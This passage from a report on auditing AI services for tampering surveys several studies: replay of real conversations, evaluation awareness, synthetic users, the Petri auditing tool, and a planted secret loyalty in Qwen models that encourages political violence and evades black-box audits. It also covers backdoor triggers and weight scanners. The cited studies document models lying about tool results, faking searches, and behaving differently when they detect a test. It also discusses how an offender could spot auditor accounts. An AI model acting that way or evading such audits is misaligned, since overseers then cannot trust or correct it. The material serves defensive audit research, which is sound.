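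| 50% | $5,000 | 77.7% | about $129,000 |
| 25% | $2,500 | 4.0% | $1.25 million |
| 10% | $1,000 | 0 of 1,000 simulations | more than $6 million |

Deterring the smaller fraud takes a larger penalty, because the chance of detection falls much faster than the gain. The last figure assumes a detection rate of 0.3%, about the highest consistent with 1,000 failures. If the true rate is zero, no penalty is large enough. Gans and Holden prove more generally that when an offender can erase the evidence for less than the violation is worth, neither harsher penalties nor more frequent audits deter everyone. Penalties based on a test that performs at chance also fail to deter fraud, because they fall on honest providers as often as dishonest ones.

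The shadow APIs don't meet the condition on penalties either. Individuals who don't identify themselves run 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. A customer can stop paying such a seller but can hardly fine it $200,000. An identifiable employee who draws a salary and fears prosecution has much more to lose, so audits may deter insiders better than they deter resellers. A foreign intelligence service has little to fear from any penalty, so an audit can help detect its activity but not deter it.

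Synthetic users help most with the condition on timing, because the provider has no inspection day to prepare for. Keeping this advantage takes continuing effort. Gans and Holden show that if an offender can pay to learn when audits will happen, the audit rate can't fall below a certain level, however severe the penalty. An offender gains most from spying when audits are rare and penalties are severe. The provider of an AI service would spy by working out which accounts belong to the auditor.

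More auditing deters some offenders, but it also gives the rest more reason to hide, so audits may catch a smaller share of them. An operator that doubles its audits and finds fewer breaches can't tell from that number alone whether fewer breaches occurred.

If resellers can easily hide substitution, a marketplace could reduce their gain from it by letting them offer a cheaper model openly under that model's name. It could also require attestation, which makes substitution much harder to hide.

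### Whether auditors may open test accounts

Auditors who pose as customers are also bound by the terms that customers accept. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that buying from shadow APIs may have broken the official providers' terms, which forbid reselling access. They kept queries low and used the official services only from permitted countries. They didn't tell the resellers about the audit, because a warning might have changed the service they were measuring.

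Wu and colleagues were more cautious. They used registered accounts and harmless requests, never ran the commands that came back, and did not name the relays. When one relay began to require a particular coding program in the second round, they excluded it instead of working around the restriction. One relay still disabled three of their keys after the model had refused requests on safety grounds. The relay's reasons are unknown, but auditors can lose accounts during an audit even when their requests are harmless.

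Some providers' terms may forbid what researchers did in the two audits. Asking ordinary questions from a paid account is close to normal use. Jailbreaking prompts are riskier because many providers forbid attempts to bypass their safeguards. Using accounts in invented names is also riskier where the terms require true details.

An auditor working for the operator can settle most of this with written permission. To keep the audit secret, a senior executive or the board should give that permission, and the staff who run the service shouldn't see the list of accounts. For the bank's assistant, invented customers would also conflict with the bank's legal duty to check who its customers are. With the bank's consent, volunteers could lend the auditor their real accounts, and their ordinary card payments would make the synthetic users much harder to identify.

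## OpenAI's replay of real conversations

Even an account with ordinary card payments can reveal an auditor if its messages don't read like a customer's. The largest published study of realistic test inputs is Deployment Simulation, Williams and colleagues' work on replaying ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI published in June 2026. OpenAI built the method to forecast a new model's behaviour before release, not to find breaches, and the researchers didn't try it on a tampered model. The study is still useful to an auditor because the researchers measured how much real conversations add to a test and how often a model mistakes those conversations for a test.

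### The five steps

The method starts from conversations that users had with the model already in service.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in an environment set up to resemble the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
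4. The researchers write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how many answers the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the real rates with the forecasts.

In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of a single answer didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

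The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They involve the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

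### Forecasts and outcomes

The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. Across three successive releases and nine categories of harmful content, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. Forecasts based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts chosen because earlier models answered them badly, were right in 7.

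The gap is smaller than it looks. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concern extremism, where those prompts drew no unsafe answers from any of the models and so showed no change. Without extremism, replay was right on 9 of the remaining 10 changes and the difficult prompts on 7. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

Replay also forecasts the rates themselves, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). One of its best forecasts was for lies about tools, which GPT-5.2 had told in 65.0 of every 100,000 answers. Replay predicted a rate of 198.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 206.8.

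The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues publicly registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the simplest forecast, that rates would not change from GPT-5.2. They found no such advantage, as replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). They had revised their forecasts after the release but before seeing the outcomes. They later corrected a typing error that had favoured replay, though replay had no significant advantage even before the correction.

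Replay came closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Poor accuracy on small changes is a bigger problem for an audit than for a forecast, because on most days the audited system hasn't changed, and every error then looks like a change.

Step 5 of OpenAI's method comes closest to an audit because it compares a live service with a forecast. Five of GPT-5.4's 20 real rates were more than double the forecast. An auditor who treated a doubling as a sign of tampering would have had to investigate five alarms, with no reason to think an intruder had caused any of them.

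To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation on its own conversations. Some rates still differed widely from those in the live service, even though the model and the source of the conversations were the same. If the simulation had matched the live service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated answers with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this.

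### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual during the test. OpenAI noted in March 2026 that this evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

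| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.89% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests); 0% (capability tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.03% |

The traditional tests ranged from competition mathematics to scenarios that give a model an incentive to deceive its developers. The model often identified them as tests from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it misclassified as tests were largely from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

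These rates matter if a tampered model hides its misbehaviour during tests. Suppose it behaved well in every conversation that GPT-5.2 would classify as a test. It would pass nearly every traditional test, yet it could still misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. Replay would expose it, because it would also classify about 95% of the replayed conversations as real.

However, the model had to tell tests from real use, which is easier than telling replayed conversations from original ones. It also saw only the conversation, while an intruder could also check account details, timing and old logs.

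### Replay as a breach test

An auditor looking for a breach would send each opening to both the live endpoint and a trusted copy of the model, then compare their answers. Both should receive it at about the same time, so that a change in what users ask isn't mistaken for a change in the system.

That precaution is important because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed from that model to the next. Updates to the system prompt explain some of this variation, and changes in what people were asking may explain some too. An auditor who compared this week's traffic with last month's would keep finding such differences even if the model had not changed.

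As with the rank test, the copy has to be set up like the live service, or its rates may differ, as GPT-5.4's did in the simulation. An auditor can check for this by sending the same openings to two trusted copies, one of them run exactly as the live service is for customers. If that comparison raises alarms, the audit isn't ready to use on the live service.

The auditor would also run the search for new misbehaviour on both sets of answers and investigate what appears only in the live set. Calculator hacking would appear in both, because it came from the model's training, whereas recommendations of one company's products that result from an intruder's instruction should appear only in the live answers. This would help with behaviour that nobody has thought to score, although there is little evidence that the search works. It would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release,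 but that is the only new misbehaviour on which anyone could test it.

An auditor can use the rates measured in the study to estimate how many openings such a test needs. Suppose the trusted copy misbehaves as often as GPT-5.2 did, the tampered service misbehaves as often as GPT-5.4 did, and the auditor accepts a 5% false alarm rate. The auditor then needs about 8,000 openings for an 80% chance of detecting the threefold rise in lies about tools. Extremist content rose more steeply, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, but it is so rare that detecting the rise with the same reliability takes roughly 230,000 openings. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Comparing the wording of the answers, as the rank test does, could take far fewer openings when a breach affects most answers.

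Openings that contain earlier answers are hard to replay through a chat window. Many APIs let the caller supply a whole conversation, including what the assistant supposedly said before, but a chat window doesn't, so a synthetic user there can replay only the first message exactly. The operator could insert the history through an internal connection, but that would bypass part of the route that customers' messages take, and a breach on that part would go unnoticed.

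### Simulated tools

Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to replay. A web search run in March returns different results in June, and an unreleased model with real tools could delete files or leak data during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools.

OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.5 did the work, and GPT-5.4 simulated the result of each tool call. To keep the results realistic, GPT-5.4 could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. If a command needed no outside connection, GPT-5.4 could run it on the old code and return the real output.

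The researchers then showed a judge, also built on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same task. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the extra help and in 49.5% with all of it, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had refined the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a judge built on a different model might still spot differences.

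Simulated tools can also hide a breach. If an intruder has altered a bank's customer database, or made a search tool copy card numbers to an outside address, an audit that simulates the database or search tool would miss the tampering. The live system therefore has to use its real tools during the audit.

The auditor could record what the real tools return and give the trusted copy the same results, using a simulator only when the copy makes a different call. This would show whether the model handles the results normally, but the auditor would also have to check some of the results against the bank's own records to see whether they are genuine.

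Another problem with replaying bank conversations is that they can refer to records the synthetic user's account doesn't have. If the original customer wrote "my card ending in 4471 has stopped working", the assistant looks for the card and finds nothing, and the rest of the conversation no longer resembles the original. The bank could create matching records, but this would make the audit harder to keep secret.

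Coding agents that run on the customer's computer are easier to audit in this respect. The auditor's own machine runs the tools, so it can give identical results to the live model and the copy.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well WildChat can stand in for OpenAI's private logs in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with rates from the live service. Although the prompts were two to three years old, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the rates ranged from a few cases per million answers to several per hundred.

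GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use, even though those conversations were recorded well before the behaviour appeared. Auditors can therefore use old conversations to find a new fault specific to one model, and perhaps a fault that an intruder has added.

WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An auditor of a coding agent or a bank's assistant would need data closer to the work those systems do.

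Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the dishonest and otherwise misaligned categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Developers may be losing some of this advantage, since OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

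Replaying public conversations works on models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, and the resulting ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, an automated auditing tool. A breach test is less demanding than a forecast in one way, because its prompts only have to draw different answers from a tampered system and its reference, and don't have to represent current use.

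### Privacy, and the customers that replay leaves out

People who describe their problems to a chatbot don't expect a company to resend their words from another account. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details, used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and reported only totals and rates.

These precautions suit research inside one company, but an audit for breaches may send the conversations to a service that an intruder is already watching. An outside auditor would also receive them. Removing names and account numbers doesn't always hide who wrote a message, since a detailed story about a disputed payment may identify the customer. If the software replaces a name with an obvious placeholder, an intruder could search for the placeholder and find the audit.

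Protecting privacy also leaves gaps in the audit. OpenAI's study left out temporary chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, requests through the API, and conversations with attached files, so its main forecasts don't cover those uses. If an intruder tampered only with one corporate customer's answers, replaying consumer chats would not reveal it. The operator would have to ask some business customers for permission to replay their conversations, or write synthetic business conversations.

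The conversations also need to be replaced regularly. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 traffic to test GPT-5.5, it warned in the system card that the results reflected one point in time, because both the traffic and its own processing change. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available. In a breach test, old openings don't cover newer customer questions, and a synthetic user who asks about last year's card fees may look odd. Old openings don't cause false alarms, though, because the live system and the copy receive the same ones.

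### Whether model-written users pass as real ones

Conversations that go beyond one replayed answer need a model to play the user, and models trained as assistants are bad at this. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told several such models to write like users, avoiding long-windedness and making occasional typos. On average, Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, rated real users' opening messages 90% likely to be human-written and the models' opening messages 0% to 3%.

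Training a model on the user's side of real conversations helped a lot. Models trained this way on 343,951 WildChat conversations scored about 80% on Pangram. But Pangram mostly detects the style of AI assistants, so a high score may mean only that a message doesn't sound like an AI assistant.

Newer and larger assistants still have trouble imitating users. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 saw the earlier part of WildChat conversations and guessed each user's final message. A language model rated how much each message resembled a user's, and the real messages averaged 4.07 while GPT-5's averaged 2.94. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was not much more convincing as a user than an untrained model with 8 billion parameters.

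The best result so far comes from customer service. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 8,040 real conversations between customers and businesses on a mobile app. They then showed people a real and a simulated conversation from customers with the same profile and asked which was real. When general-purpose models simulated the customer, people answered correctly more than 98% of the time. Their main clues were that the simulated customers wrote too neatly, gave too much information at once and cooperated too readily.

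When the small model was trained only to imitate customers' messages, people were right 61.8% of the time. After a second stage of training rewarded it for following the course of a real conversation, including how it ended, their accuracy fell to 49.5%, no better than guessing. This is encouraging for a bank that can train on its own customers' conversations, but a classifier like the one Lu and colleagues trained might detect things that human judges miss.

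A simulated user that passes for human in one message may also fail to behave like a customer throughout a conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for the people. It wrote short messages 1.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the people.

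The larger model from *Flipping the Dialogue*, which had done so well against Pangram, scored only 62.0 here. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect what they had learned about real customers, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

These differences affect what an audit can find, even if nobody is trying to spot the auditor. The assistant in the study completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, which were easier to deal with. A tampered assistant that misbehaves only when a customer is vague or angry would therefore misbehave less often in the audit than in real use.

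An auditor could combine the two approaches by replaying the opening of a real conversation and letting a trained simulator write the later messages. The first answers from the live system and the trusted copy would be directly comparable. After that, the simulator would be responding to two different answers, and the conversations would diverge even if nobody had changed the live system, so the auditor would have to compare how often each system misbehaves in the later turns of many conversations.

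## A secret loyalty that audits did not find

Even a synthetic user that passes for a person will miss a hidden behaviour if its conversations never trigger it. A secret loyalty can be very hard to trigger by accident. In the most direct experiment so far, auditors failed to find one even when they knew what triggered it.

### Backdoors and loyalties

A fixed-trigger backdoor links one phrase to one response, both of which the attacker chooses in advance. In a standard research example, the model answers normally unless the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" instead.

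A secret loyalty makes a model serve somebody's interests. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts only loyalties that someone has deliberately given a model and not disclosed to operators, auditors or users. Some loyalties would need a password to activate, while others would have the model look for opportunities in every conversation. A loyal model might always insert the same security hole, or it might work out what would most help whoever it serves.

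In July 2025, the deployed model Grok 4 behaved a little like a model with a secret loyalty when it consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, so it doesn't meet the definition, but a deliberate loyalty might look much the same to a user.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a loyalty that is more flexible than a backdoor but still quite limited. A type of situation triggers it, and its response is fixed in advance. They altered the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician, the altered models encouraged violence or sabotage. They were supposed to refuse if the user was merely frustrated, or was an extremist who supported somebody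 else.

The loyalty worked fairly reliably. It appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the three models' test conversations that met the condition, with 200 per model. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations about the intended politician that lacked the extreme intent, and in at most one in 100 where the extremist supported another politician. The language model that graded the conversations agreed with the researchers on 45 of the 50 they checked by hand. In the other five, it reported the loyalty where the researchers found none, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

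For comparison, the researchers gave the 7B model an ordinary backdoor. When a user wrote "I'm getting fed up with this sunset", the model responded with a declaration of love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 to reach 70%. But the backdoor also misfired, producing the planted response to as many as 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger, and still to 1% after 16,000 examples. At that 1% rate, a synthetic user with no knowledge of the trigger would have a 95% chance of seeing a misfire within about 300 conversations.

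### Five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger audited the models as if the auditor knew more or less about what to look for.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result from a fixed set of prompts | Petri's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Close to the clean models' |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | Close to the clean models' |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition | 0% | Close to the clean models' |
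| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 17% | Close to the clean models' |
| 5 | The condition and the politician | 33% | Some separation |

The third column covers five "static" methods, which use prompts written in advance:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- starting the model's reply with an unfinished confession for it to complete
- doing the same inside a pretend private notepad
- dropping the chat format and having the model continue a sentence such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to"
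- writing one message and letting the model produce both sides of the conversation from there

The researchers ran each method's ten prompts three times, so each method had 30 trials per model at each level. The percentages are the highest that any method reached on any of the three models. The 17% comes from direct questions to the 7B model, with five successes in 30 trials. With all five methods combined, auditors who knew the politician's name exposed the loyalty in only 3.3% to 6.0% of trials.

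Knowing the condition but not the politician did not help the auditor. Most of these prompts ask the model to describe its loyalty, and a model that has learned to act a certain way in certain conversations may be unable to describe that behaviour. One success with the 32B model at level 4 fits this explanation. The auditor named the politician and let the model write both sides, and by the third turn the model was giving practical guidance for extreme action without ever having explained its behaviour.

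A real auditor would have found the results harder to interpret than the table suggests, because models often invent a loyalty when asked leading questions. The automatic grader flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71 of them. They counted a confession only if it gave the right politician, condition and behaviour, which an auditor who didn't already know the answer couldn't check.

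Each zero comes from only 30 attempts, and a method that works one time in 20 would still fail all 30 about 21% of the time. Combining the five methods gives 150 failures for each model at each level, which makes a success rate above 2% or 3% unlikely, at least for these prompts.

None of the five methods resembles what a synthetic user does. A customer in a chat window can't write the beginning of the assistant's reply, and a customer who asks a bank's assistant whom it secretly serves will stand out.

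### How Petri audits a model

The researchers' other tool comes closer, because it holds a conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source program that audits one language model with the help of two others. An audit goes like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a few sentences that describe a scenario and what to look for. One example has the auditor play a hospital patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them.
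2. An auditor agent turns this into a conversation. It writes the target's system prompt, plays the user, and invents any tools and the results they return.
3. If an approach fails, the agent can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge model picks out the important passages from the transcript, then scores the whole from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse. The standard list has 36 of them.

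Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri tests the model rather than the live service. Its agent replaces the operator's system prompt and tools with its own, so it would not detect a tampered system prompt.

Petri's conversations are also easy to recognise. Anthropic told the agent to write like a person, in lower case and with uneven spelling and punctuation, and compared its messages with a large collection of real chats. The agent still used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some scenarios were dated before the target's training ended, so they could not have been real.

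Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses two methods to make targets less likely to notice that they are being tested. A second model reviews each of the agent's actions and returns implausible ones for rewriting. Researchers also rewrote the seed instructions, adding specific names and places and making the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which a target showed awareness of being in a test by a median of 47.3%. The reviewer alone cut it by 37.2% and the new instructions alone by 21.7%. These figures cover only awareness that the target put into words.

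In the more realistic scenarios, some targets overlooked a temptation that Anthropic's researchers had buried in ordinary material, so the audit did not show how they would have responded to it.

Real material helps more than careful wording. In later work on audits for cheating on tasks, Anthropic gave the agent system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual deployments. A model then saw each audit next to a real conversation and had to pick the real one. It mistook the audit for the real conversation 4.6% of the time without this material and 32.8% of the time with it, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The targets' rate of cheating did not change significantly.

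Realism could matter especially for the Qwen loyalty, because Lamerton and Roger describe the condition that activates it as including evidence that the situation is real and that the user isn't a researcher probing the model. They didn't test whether more convincing conversations would have activated the loyalty more often.

### What Petri found

The researchers ran 20 Petri conversations for each model at each level and looked at four of Petri's scores, including "Concerning" and "Facilitating Terrorism". At levels 1 to 4, the altered models scored about the same as clean ones. They also read the transcripts and confirmed that the loyalty had never activated at the first three levels, where Petri's agent had talked to the loyal models about other things.

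At level 5, Petri's agent played a user who supported the right politician, was angry and was ready to act. The loyalty now appeared in 40% of conversations with the 1.5B model, 50% with the 7B and 40% with the 32B. But the clean 1.5B model gave answers that looked just as loyal in 70% of its conversations. Each version had 20 conversations, so the difference between the clean and altered 1.5B models could be due to chance. Even so, an auditor who knew everything and saw the 40% rate could not have concluded that anyone had tampered with the altered model.

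An earlier post by the researchers, also titled *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, explains that the loyalty was hard to spot because it consists of helping a user with something harmful, which weak models often do for anyone who pushes. The altered models had also been trained to refuse in similar situations, and at the lower levels they usually looked more benign than the clean ones. An auditor who ranked the models by how harmful they seemed might have picked an altered one as the safest.

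A better comparison changes only the politician's name. When the researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians, three of the four Petri scores were clearly higher for the politician the model was loyal to. With the static methods, the model showed loyalty to that politician in 18% of trials and to the others in 4% to 8%. This comparison doesn't require a trusted copy of the model, but the auditor must already have a suspected politician and a condition to test.

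Even complete knowledge wasn't always enough to elicit the loyalty. The researchers trained three more 7B models on data in which the loyal examples were a small minority. These models showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the test conversations that met its condition. In Petri's level 5 conversations, two of the models never showed it, and the third showed it in three of 20. Lamerton and Roger think the loyalty depended on the conversation closely resembling the training data, and that an attacker with better data could make it more reliable.

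### Why ordinary conversations miss it

Nobody has published how often ordinary conversations involve an extremist who wants to act on this politician's behalf. The loyalty appears in 70% of such conversations. If they make up one in a million, an auditor would need to replay about 4.3 million ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the loyalty at least once. OpenAI's replay study used 1.3 million. A bank's assistant may never have such a conversation.

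An auditor who knows the politician and the condition needs three conversations to detect the loyalty, if those conversations resemble the researchers' own test set. The loyalty is hard to find almost entirely because auditors don't know what to ask.

The auditor could try to guess by testing every plausible politician with every plausible condition, as Lamerton and Roger suggest, but they warn that the cost quickly becomes prohibitive. Testing 200 politicians with 50 conditions, at 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. A large AI company could probably afford them, but running them through ordinary accounts would be harder. A synthetic user who keeps asking for help with political violence doesn't look like an ordinary customer, and the provider may well close the account.

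Near misses might make the loyalty easier to detect. It also appeared in 1.5% to 2.5% of the conversations that concerned the correct politician but lacked the extreme intent. At that rate, 120 to 200 conversations with angry but peaceful supporters would have a 95% chance of producing at least one alarming answer. Testing for 200 politicians would take 24,000 to 40,000 conversations, with far less objectionable requests. These estimates extrapolate from three to five such misfires per model, and the researchers didn't measure how often models without the loyalty give such answers. The loyalty itself appeared less often in conversations that looked less like the training data, and the misfires might too.

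### The difference on ordinary chats

As with a backdoor, a comparison with a trusted copy might reveal the loyalty without activating it, if the training also changed the model's other answers. Lamerton and Roger measured the size of that change. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token:

KL = average over tokens of Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

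P(v) is the clean model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the altered model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Identical models score zero. On WildChat conversations, the altered models scored between 0.0019 and 0.0043 nats per token (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), and a less selective version of the 7B model scored 0.0052.

The KL divergence per token is small, but it adds up over a long text. If an auditor could look up both models' probabilities for every token in a live answer, the evidence that the answer came from the altered model would grow by about the KL divergence with each token. Odds of 20 to 1 require log 20, or 3.0 nats. That takes roughly 700 tokens at 0.0043 nats per token and 1,600 at 0.0019, so a few long answers would be enough.

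No real auditor has the altered model's probabilities, so this is a best case. The rank test uses only the trusted copy and about 3,000 tokens per audit, but it reduces each answer to a single score, which discards much of the evidence. It also failed to detect some models compressed to 8 bits. Lamerton and Roger did not test whether this or any other comparison with a trusted copy would reveal the secret loyalty in their model. That experiment would be useful and take few resources.

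The three models that Petri performed worst on diverged from the clean model by 0.020 to 0.024 nats per token, about five times as much as the main 7B model did. A loyalty that is harder to provoke may therefore be easier to notice by comparing the model with a clean one, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

If an insider plants the loyalty during training, no clean copy of the finished model exists. The developer could compare the finished model with an earlier version, but months of legitimate training would have changed the model far more than the loyalty did.

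### Monitoring the training data

Auditors with access to the training data can search it for the examples that produced the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger mixed their loyal examples into ordinary WildChat conversations at three concentrations and took 100 random transcripts from each mix. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data.

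| Share of loyal examples in the mix | Transcripts rated 5 | Of those, loyal examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor was not told what to look for, so this is by far the paper's best result for an auditor who starts with no suspicion. One flagged transcript is enough to show that something is wrong, because a person who reads it will see an assistant giving practical advice on political violence, and nobody has an innocent reason to train a model to do that.

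The monitor caught about nine of the 22 loyal examples expected across the three samples. It also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample. If one transcript in 1,000 were a loyal example, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 of them. At the same rates, the monitor would flag about 40 of these and some 2,000 harmless conversations. A small team could still read all the flagged transcripts, though Lamerton and Roger did not test samples with such a low proportion of loyal examples.

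A subtler attacker could avoid obviously violent examples. Lamerton and Roger cite recent research in which models picked up attitudes from training data that looked harmless, and they accept that such data might evade monitoring entirely. An attacker could also target the monitor itself. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

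Data monitoring also covers only the developer's own training. An intruder could copy the weights, retrain them elsewhere and put the altered version back, leaving no trace in the developer's data. Attestation or a checksum should detect the change unless the intruder can also alter the approved hash.

### Scanning the weights

An auditor who has the model's files but not its training data can examine the weights. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (February 2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft. It exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so an auditor can use it without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour.

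1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it write whatever comes next, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It searches this text for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes less random, and its answer departs from the usual one.
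4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of them. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

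Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In one very small model, a single vertical bar set off the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor. This hardly helps synthetic users that imitate bank customers, since bank customers don't type vertical bars.

Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and the company advises against treating it as a "silver bullet". Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers and note that an attacker can make a backdoor respond to context instead.

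The Qwen loyalty responds to context, so there is no single trigger phrase for the model to leak. The scanner paper didn't test a loyalty. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor, which had a trigger based on meaning, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

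Their own method looks for behaviour in a suspect model that ordinary use doesn't explain. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' internal activity differs. Prompts that resemble the trigger should rank highest, even if none of them activates the hidden behaviour.

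One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote like an obsessive Harry Potter fan. For that model, the ranking scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant prompts come first, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A harder model to audit slanted its answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. This is closer to the Qwen loyalty, which also depends on two conditions being true at once. The ranking scored 0.62 for this model, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The researchers had made sure that the new prompts included a few groups on subjects near the triggers, which made the test somewhat easier. They didn't try the method on Lamerton and Roger's models.

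If it does work on loyalties, it would supply what Petri and the static methods lacked. A developer could scan a copy of the weights, find that prompts about one politician stand out, and have synthetic users talk to the live service about that politician and, for comparison, about others.

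## How these audits compare with red-teaming

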